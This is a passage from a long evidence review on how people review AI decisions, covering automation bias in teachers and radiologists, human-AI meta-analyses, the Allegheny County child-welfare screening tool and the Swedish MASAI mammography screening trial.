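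Their explanation is that teachers let a strict AI's grade stand because they see the AI as competent and accountable. Megalokonomou makes the same point in *AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's summary of the research, saying that people read strictness as competence but do not give a lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt.

The ratings fit this explanation poorly. On average, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, although the difference was smaller for harsh grades. An indirect effect is the product of two links, from the label to the rating and from the rating to the gap. If the AI label lowered the ability rating, the product can be positive only if higher ratings went with smaller gaps, but the explanation requires the opposite. The teachers also rated the grader after grading, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just done.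 These objections don't undermine the effect of the label, because it is based on random assignment, but the cause of the effect is still uncertain.

The teachers showed the label effect even though they were sceptical of AI in general. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.3. The label effect for harsh grades was largest, at between 0.44 and 0.49 points, among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. Monash Business School presents this as one of the study's most striking findings. However, some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap, so the finding is weak evidence that these teachers review AI less carefully than their colleagues.

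### From a label to real review

Changing only the label keeps the error the same, so any systematic difference in how teachers corrected it must come from what they believed about the source. In real use, an AI and a colleague make different mistakes, so a comparison between them would mix the effects of the reviewer's beliefs and the difficulty of the errors.

But the experiment does not provide the rates needed to judge a real review step. Every suggested grade was wrong, so the experiment could not measure the false override rate, and a teacher who distrusted every suggestion would have done well. Each teacher also checked only one exercise, so they had no time to grow complacent, as happened over many shifts in Tempe, or to learn where the AI tends to fail.

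The list of correct and incorrect parts made this error unusually easy to find. People who review discriminatory recommendations or code written by AI agents rarely have such a list. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make reviewers rely more on an AI or prompt them to judge more independently. The figure for real grading could therefore be higher or lower than 22%. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a planned follow-up to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI grades from bad ones.

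### Radiologists and wrong mammogram suggestions

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

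With these results, we can apply the review formula from the first section. The last column below assumes that the radiologists did equally well with correct suggestions throughout. Before any review, 30% of the suggestions in the second set were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Calculated error rate in the second set |
|---|---|---|---|
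| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

On these figures, review by the two less experienced groups increased the number of errors. They corrected a quarter or less of the wrong suggestions and changed about a fifth of the right ones to wrong answers. The very experienced group introduced roughly as many errors as it corrected, although its members averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

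The experiment is weaker evidence of how radiologists perform in a clinic, because the AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures to clinical practice. The experiment also compared mammograms with right suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, so the fall in accuracy reflects both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice.

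*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a study in which nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's marks were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated the affected scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

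This seems to conflict with the drop in accuracy among the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study. The two results are closer for false alarms, since those radiologists were also much less swayed than inexperienced ones when the suggested category was too high. Both studies had very few experts, so we can't conclude from either that experience makes a reviewer safe. Experience may help more where staff have information the model lacks, as some child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County do.

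### When people and AI do better together

The mammogram calculation matches a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

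People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI, as in most human review.

The largest difference came from whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combinations gained when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46) and lost when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research. The AI was 73% accurate on both. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. The likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at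 knowing when to trust the AI's answer.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a loss when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and a gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). However, the gain was not clearly different from zero and rested on only 34 results.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so individual results may contain extraction errors.

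These averages suggest that if models become more accurate than reviewers on more tasks, review will lower accuracy more often. Review may still be worthwhile where missing an error does far more harm than wrongly overriding the model, but pooled averages do not measure how often reviewers catch rare, disastrous errors.

### The Yale trial with consultants, analysts and managers

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested how people's work changes as language models improve. In this trial at Yale University, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 models or with none. Experienced professionals graded the work on a scale from 0 to 7.

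On analytical and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52. Models working alone improved by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them, and the strongest averaged above 6. People who worked with a model averaged about 4.35, however strong the model was. They did better than the weakest models did alone (3.3 to 3.7), but worse than the strongest did alone.

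Participants in the trial worked with a chatbot on their own tasks and were not given a finished answer to approve, so the trial doesn't prove that human review removes the gains from better models. They may have used the model for only part of a task, or asked it less useful questions than the researchers did. Merali suggests that people settle for a certain quality, and that they can improve only on output close to their own level. Neither explanation was tested separately. Each year of model progress still cut the time per task by about 8%.

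An earlier trial by the same researcher did not find the limit on quality seen in the Yale trial. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators one of 13 models or none, and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in model compute. The limit is therefore not general, but the two trials differ in both profession and task, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

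### Judging before seeing the answer

Researchers have tried several ways to make people rely less on wrong suggestions. One is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

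In one design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. Comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Measure | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
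| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system, 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers (d = 0.66, on a scale much like that of Hedges' g). People working without AI still did much better on those questions. The forcing designs reduced usability modestly. People found them more complex than an immediate suggestion, but no more mentally demanding. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so these results give no evidence that judging first works better than a delay.

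Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy over all questions (d = 0.03), because the benefit on wrong suggestions and the loss on right ones roughly cancelled out. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time and these rates had stayed the same, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy by about four percentage points. Forcing is therefore best suited to decisions where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

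In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off with a different method. Their participants questioned a language model about difficult problems, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

Questions about an AI's plan have worked less well. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, one had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and one did both. According to the abstract, the assumption questions reduced overreliance most effectively. But they outperformed only the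 questions about changed steps (Cramér's V = 0.19, a small effect), and no group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. A further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback. The questions did not measurably increase overall mental load, so their main drawback is the time they take.

### Explanations and stated confidence

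An explanation should help a reviewer find a flaw in the AI's reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In the meal experiment, people who saw a wrong suggestion with an explanation found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without AI. This comparison does not isolate the explanation's effect, because the first group also saw the suggestion.

The pooled evidence on explanations conflicts. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference to combined performance, but Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The newer result was one of many exploratory comparisons, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. People can also outperform unaided people simply by following a good AI more often,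 so the newer result is compatible with explanations increasing automation bias.

Experiments are more informative when researchers analyse wrong answers separately. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were factually correct with help from an AI. They tended to rely too much on its verdict when they also saw its evidence and reasoning. Showing them two outputs with contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce this over-reliance, much as arguments for both answers had helped Recchia's participants. These results suggest that explanations are more useful when they give a reviewer a reason to disagree than when they only defend the AI's answer.

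Showing people an AI's confidence has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Dratsch proposed it as a remedy in RSNA's press release, but the mammogram experiment did not test it. In the meal experiment, a message that gave the AI's confidence when it was uncertain did not work significantly better than an explanation alone. The 2024 meta-analysis also found no significant effect, and people in *Human-AI Complementarity* relied too much on verdicts that came with a confidence level. A confidence number is quick to read, but it can be misleadingly high on unfamiliar inputs.

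### Incentives, accountability and dividing the work

The plateau in the Yale trial occurred even though participants were paid extra for good work. They earned $15 per task and another $15 if their work scored at least 5 out of 7, but they still did not match the strongest models. Everyone was offered the bonus, so the trial could not measure its effect.

Dratsch also suggested making reviewers feel accountable for their decisions. Neither experiment measured the effect of doing so, because the mammogram experiment did not vary accountability and the responsibility ratings in the teacher experiment were about the supposed grader, not the teacher. Accountability could also do harm, since reviewers who fear blame for missed errors might change more correct answers. A fair test would have to measure both missed errors and correct answers that reviewers changed.

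Another option is to stop showing people the AI's complete answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, including 76 it got wrong. Seeing the model's two most likely answers made people more accurate when the model was right, but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this imbalance.

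The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031 for the comparison with the better of the two alone), though this too was exploratory. This approach requires a task that divides into parts a person can judge independently. Someone must also decide in advance which parts to give to people, and they may not know where the model will fail.

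## Child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County

Call screeners at the Department of Human Services (DHS) in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, help decide which reports of possible child neglect need an investigation. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score for each family. The screeners know what the caller reported, but the tool's model does not have that information. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through an intrusive and unnecessary investigation.

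### From the call to the decision

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse, so the tool has no influence on those reports. For the rest, which mostly allege neglect, staff can order an investigation ("screen in") or close the report without one ("screen out"). These discretionary reports made up 85% of the sample in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

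Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe the usual order of work:

1. The screener takes the call and records the allegation and the people involved.
2. The screener looks those people up in county databases, which hold records of earlier child-welfare reports, criminal history and use of public mental health services.
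3. The screener assesses the danger to the children and recommends whether to investigate.
4. The screener runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest).
5. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the final decision.

The screener thus forms a view before seeing the score, as in one of the cognitive forcing designs tested on meal photographs.

Developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. One model predicted whether a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and another predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Each model sorted its predictions into 20 bands, and staff saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in a report. Later versions predict only removal, because a new report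 can reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

The first version marked a report as a "mandatory" screen-in if any child's removal score was 18 or more. Despite the name, a supervisor could still screen the report out after documenting the reasons.

Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes the rules that later replaced this flag. A score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the household triggered a high-risk protocol, which set the default to an investigation. A score of 1 to 12 with no child under seven set the default to no investigation. In both cases staff saw the name of the protocol instead of a number, and supervisors regularly overrode the default. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot influence what they find in the home.

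### When the tool showed wrong scores

During the tool's first year and a half, a technical fault made some database queries return zeros in place of a family's real history, so the tool calculated some scores from wrong inputs. This created a natural experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately, because it involved showing screeners false scores about real children.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 discretionary reports from August 2016 to December 2017. For each report, they compared the score staff had seen with the score the tool should have shown, taken from a later recalculation. The two scores matched or nearly matched for most reports.

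The researchers first checked whether staff used the tool. Staff screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but among reports that qualified for the mandatory flag, the share rose from 58% to 71%. Staff had therefore changed their decisions, so the researchers next examined whether staff also followed scores that were wrong.

| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
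| Tool showed a mandatory flag (all such reports) | 66% |
| Tool showed a mandatory flag by mistake | 57% |
| Shown score 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Shown score 11 to 15, all other reports | around 30% |

Staff followed mistaken flags less often than flags in general, but they still followed most of the mistaken ones. They did much better with scores that were too low. Among reports that should have carried a flag, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The investigations tended to support their decisions. In the 11-to-15 range, more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

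The scoring errors were not random, however. In a fuller analysis, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more danger than other families with the same correct score, and staff may have responded to that danger without suspecting that the score was wrong.

The evidence on mistaken flags is also limited, since the 2022 analysis had only 41 such reports. If the 57% in the table comes from a similar number, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 72%, which includes the 66% for flags in general. Fogliato and colleagues also compared mistakenly flagged reports with similar reports that had no flag. Staff seemed more likely to screen in the flagged reports (p = 0.02, which missed the researchers' threshold of 0.01), and investigations of those reports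 led to services less often. This may be a sign of automation bias. The two comparisons are compatible, because staff could be influenced less by a false flag than by a true one and still be influenced by it.

It is also unclear whether staff noticed any errors. Before the tool existed, they already screened in more of the families that it would have given high scores, because they were reading many of the same records. A screener who relied on those records and ignored the score would produce much the same pattern of decisions as one who spotted a wrong score and corrected it. The difference matters little for safety, because in both cases the decision did not depend on a single faulty calculation.

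### Information and authority

An override adds safety when the reviewer has information that the model lacks and the authority to act on it. During the fault, staff had both. The score was calculated without part of a family's history, but staff could still find that history in the database, and they also had the information from the call. They could screen in a low-scoring family without special permission. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that many screeners had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well.

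Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. In one report, a family with a long history of county services scored 20, the maximum. The screener wanted to screen out the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would serve no purpose. In another, the tool recommended against investigating a mother who had allegedly withheld her daughter's mental health medicine. The screener planned to override it because the allegation was serious and an earlier report contained a similar one. Several staff complained that the score did not properly account for the current allegation, which was often the most important thing they knew.

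Some workers overrode the model because they interpreted information it already had differently. One worker quoted in GroupLens' summary of the research (2022) dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant to the present. That may be sensible in a particular case, but a model trained on thousands of families may better estimate how much an old record matters. The argument for an override is stronger when the reviewer has information the model lacked.

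According to the county's 2024 paper, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found that screeners also did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different details to work this out. Some felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required, which makes a formal right to override less useful.

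A more recent study, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores but paid attention to very high or low ones. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. Allegheny's staff gave the same reasons, which are general enough to be offered for a bad override as well as a good one.

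### Overrides and the racial gap

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, the range the tool labelled high risk. The county has never let the tool decide alone, so the second scenario is only a benchmark. The researchers repeated the analysis after the county supplied corrected data, in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

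| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Algorithm alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool, corrected data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

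In both datasets, the gap under the workers' decisions was less than half the gap under the algorithm alone. The original analysis found a smaller gap for workers at every cut-off score from 10 to 20, so the result does not depend on using 15 as the cut-off.

Given the same recommendation from the algorithm, workers were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child, so the original figures do not support the conclusion that workers shielded Black families from a biased algorithm. When the algorithm selected a child for investigation, workers rejected its decision for about 31% of Black children and 35% of white children. When it did not, workers investigated anyway for about 45% of Black children and 40% of white children. Workers did screen out a larger share of all Black children against the algorithm's decision (22.3%, compared with 17.6% of all white children),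 but only because the algorithm had selected a far larger share of Black children.

The gap shrank because workers often departed from the score, in both directions and for both groups. Random departures would have had a similar effect. If workers had followed the algorithm for half of the families and tossed a coin for the rest, the 20-point gap would have fallen to 10. A smaller gap is therefore good evidence that workers judged independently of the score, but not that they judged well. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers responded to changes in the score similarly regardless of the child's race, and attributed the smaller gap to the other information workers used.

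Overrides can also widen racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by the economist Alex Albright, who found that Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Screeners' unaided judgement in Allegheny is not a safe standard either. According to Allegheny County DHS, before the tool was introduced, nearly 50% of the lowest-risk reports led to an investigation, while screeners closed a quarter of the highest-risk reports without one. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that in the period before the tool, reports about Black children were 6.4 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children with the same score and similar circumstances.

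### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers cannot tell whether an override was right without knowing what would have happened otherwise. A court can remove a child only after the county has investigated the family, so when a supervisor screens out a report, nobody learns what an investigation would have found.

Suppose supervisors override 100 high-risk flags, and courts remove children from five of those families within six months, after new reports. Those five overrides look like mistakes. The other 95 families may have been safe, or in danger that nobody reported again, so the true share of mistaken overrides could be anywhere from about 5% to 100%. The records are therefore not enough to calculate the catch rate or the false override rate used in the review formula.

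Outcomes after an investigation are ambiguous too. If a family receives help and the child stays at home, the investigation may have prevented a removal or may have been unnecessary. New reports are a poor substitute for removals as an outcome measure, because they depend on whom people choose to report. Several screeners interviewed by Cheng and colleagues believed that people report Black families too readily.

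Correcting the data reversed the result of the accuracy comparison, which shows how fragile such measurements are. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the algorithm alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the algorithm and 50.4% for workers. The researchers concluded that they could not tell which was more accurate. Workers also had a different goal, since they gave weight to a child's immediate safety, while the tool predicted events up to two years away.

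Using an outcome recorded for every child, investigated or not, avoids part of this problem. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in Colorado by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, randomized whether workers could see a similar tool's score. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. It also narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. This is stronger evidence that a score can help than any before-and-after comparison. But the experiment did not measure the value of overriding a score, and only 4% of the children involved with the Colorado agency were Black.

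### The county's evaluations and its critics

The county commissioned two evaluations from Stanford University. Cheng and colleagues report that the first, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found that decisions to investigate became more accurate, while decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less so. The second compared reports from October 2019 to March 2021 with reports from before the tool was introduced. According to the county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), staff investigated fewer low-risk and more high-risk children. Removals within six months of an investigation also fell. The racial gap shrank by 32% for investigations and disappeared for removals, but neither change was statistically significant. The later period also included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

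Rittenhouse and colleagues compared racial gaps before and after August 2016, using reports up to September 2019. The gap in investigations, initially 10.9 percentage points, fell by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. They also counted missed cases, in which staff screened out a report but a child entered foster care within six months. These fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports about white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of reports about Black children.

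The reduction in missed cases came among high-risk reports, where investigation was the default and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to screen a family out. This is the best evidence against leaving overrides unrestricted. Making them harder seems to have protected some children whose reports would otherwise have been wrongly closed. It also meant that more high-risk families went through an investigation that did not lead to foster care within six months, though some of them may have received useful help.

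Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract and still work with the county. They disclose these ties, which are a reason to want independent confirmation but do not make their results wrong. Fogliato and colleagues, who studied a shorter period, found no change in the racial gap after the county began using the tool.

*Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, records a 2023 objection by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that the tool could lead the county to investigate Black families at higher rates. The county replies that racial gaps have narrowed since it began using the tool. Both claims can be true, because an algorithm that would produce a large gap by itself can be part of a process with a smaller gap than before, provided that screeners do not follow it too closely. If the county reduced the screeners'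 role, the ACLU's objection would become much stronger.

Critics also say that the tool penalizes families who use public services. A screener told Cheng and colleagues that poor families score higher because better-off parents see private therapists, and those visits don't appear in county data. The county answered that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families without benefits received. A supervisor pointed out that families on benefits often have other records, such as those from public mental health care, which may still raise their scores.

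Disability advocates have a related concern. The ACLU found that households with disabled residents received higher scores, and the first version of the tool used public behavioural health records. The county defends the tool generally by saying that the score only supports professional judgement, and it cites an ethical review that found the tool appropriate because it was more accurate than earlier methods. Neither point settles whether a disability should count against a parent. The second Stanford evaluation compared outcomes by race but not by disability.

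In discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, participants objected to predictive models in general, which they saw as wider surveillance, and said the money would do more good if it went to families. Allegheny County DHS replied that the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps and that some of their complaints concerned the child welfare system as a whole. This is a fair answer on bias but does not address whether the money could be better spent.

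### The tool in 2025 and 2026

The county still uses the tool. According to its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff combine the score with their own expertise to choose between an investigation, services and less intrusive support. Version 3 replaced version 2 in 2019, and Rittenhouse and colleagues call it the most recent version in their paper, revised in May 2026.

The tool's legal position is unresolved. *The Number That Knocks*, published by PMC Intelligence Desk in July 2026, reported that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry had been open since 2022 without public findings. The newsletter belongs to a group that campaigns against such tools, and an open inquiry does not establish discrimination. The same article describes a $6 million federal programme to pilot predictive models in child welfare, including for decisions about hotline calls. By contrast, Oregon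 stopped using its algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, partly over concerns about racial equity.

The evidence that staff resisted wrong scores is much older than the current tool. It ends in December 2017, when staff were using version 1 and many had learned the job without a score. The county could check whether today's screeners do as well by having them review closed cases with deliberately altered scores and measuring how often they catch the errors. This planted-error test would not put children at risk, because the cases are already closed.

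## AI-supported breast screening in Sweden

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), a safeguard in use long before AI. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a model could decide which mammograms need the second radiologist. A cancer registry records cancers in women whom radiologists had cleared, so the researchers could also check for missed cases, which Allegheny County could not do.

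### From double reading to triage

A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) found that double reading detects only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Screening in the region finds about five per 1,000. Double reading also requires radiologists to do twice the reading, and many countries have too few radiologists. Two radiologists discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting and either clear each woman or recall her for further tests.

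In the trial's AI group, the procedure had five steps:

1. The software, Transpara 1.7, gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its calibration is meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 go to two. The software flags the riskiest 1% as "extra high risk".
3. The radiologist, who can see the score, reads the images.
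4. If the score is 8 or more, the radiologist then turns on marks that highlight suspicious areas.
5. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her or refers the case to a consensus meeting. The instruction for extra-high-risk cases is to recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

If the software could not produce a score, the examination went through ordinary double reading. This safe-fail rule applied to 368 examinations, or 0.7%. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone.

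Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the score because they expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers. The procedure therefore relied on the kind of influence that had misled radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment.

### How the trial measured missed cancers

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two procedures in equal proportions, after their images were taken. 172 women opted out. The analysis covered 105,915 women, 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the double-reading group. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women did not.

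The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Their rate is also a better test of a reading procedure than the number of cancers found, which can rise through overdiagnosis, the detection of slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm.

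Some interval cancers grow after the screening or do not show on a mammogram, so not all of them are reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 31%. If Sweden is similar, radiologists who read every image perfectly would still miss more than two-thirds of interval cancers at screening.

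MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is at most slightly worse than the old one. This suits a procedure whose main promise is to save work. The researchers compared the two interval cancer rates as a ratio:

r = interval cancer rate with AI / interval cancer rate with double reading

They set the margin at 20%, so the AI procedure would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for r lay below 1.20. Choosing the margin is a value judgement. At the rate later observed with double reading, a 20% increase would mean one more interval cancer per about 2,800 women screened.

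Because interval cancers take years to appear, the researchers also set an early safety limit. They could stop the trial if the AI procedure found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women among the first 80,000 participants across both groups. The actual rate with the AI procedure was 6.1 per 1,000.

### Results for cancers and workload

The main results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The last three rows of the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

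| Outcome (95% confidence interval) | With AI | Double reading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | p = 0.88 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7 to 7.1) | 5.0 (4.4 to 5.6) | Ratio 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
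| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 | Rate ratio 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |

The AI procedure narrowly passed the test, with an upper limit of 1.18 against a threshold of 1.20. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Chance could easily have produced a difference of this size. A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called the 12% reduction clinically relevant, which it would be if it were real. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, notes that the reduction was not statistically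 significant but still sees a future role for AI-supported reading.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with double reading. Screening found 338 and 262 cancers respectively, so:

sensitivity with AI = 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

sensitivity with double reading = 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

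If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. Because the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, most of the additional cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Radiologists may have found them one screening round early, which can make treatment easier, or some may be overdiagnosed.

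The types of cancer found give mixed evidence about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding breast tissue, and the increase was mainly in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which had not spread and may never do so. The main type of in situ cancer did not increase in the lowest grade, where overdiagnosis is most likely. But among invasive cancers, the least aggressive grade increased most (100 with AI compared with 67 without). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 cm or more advanced (38 compared with 48), although Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

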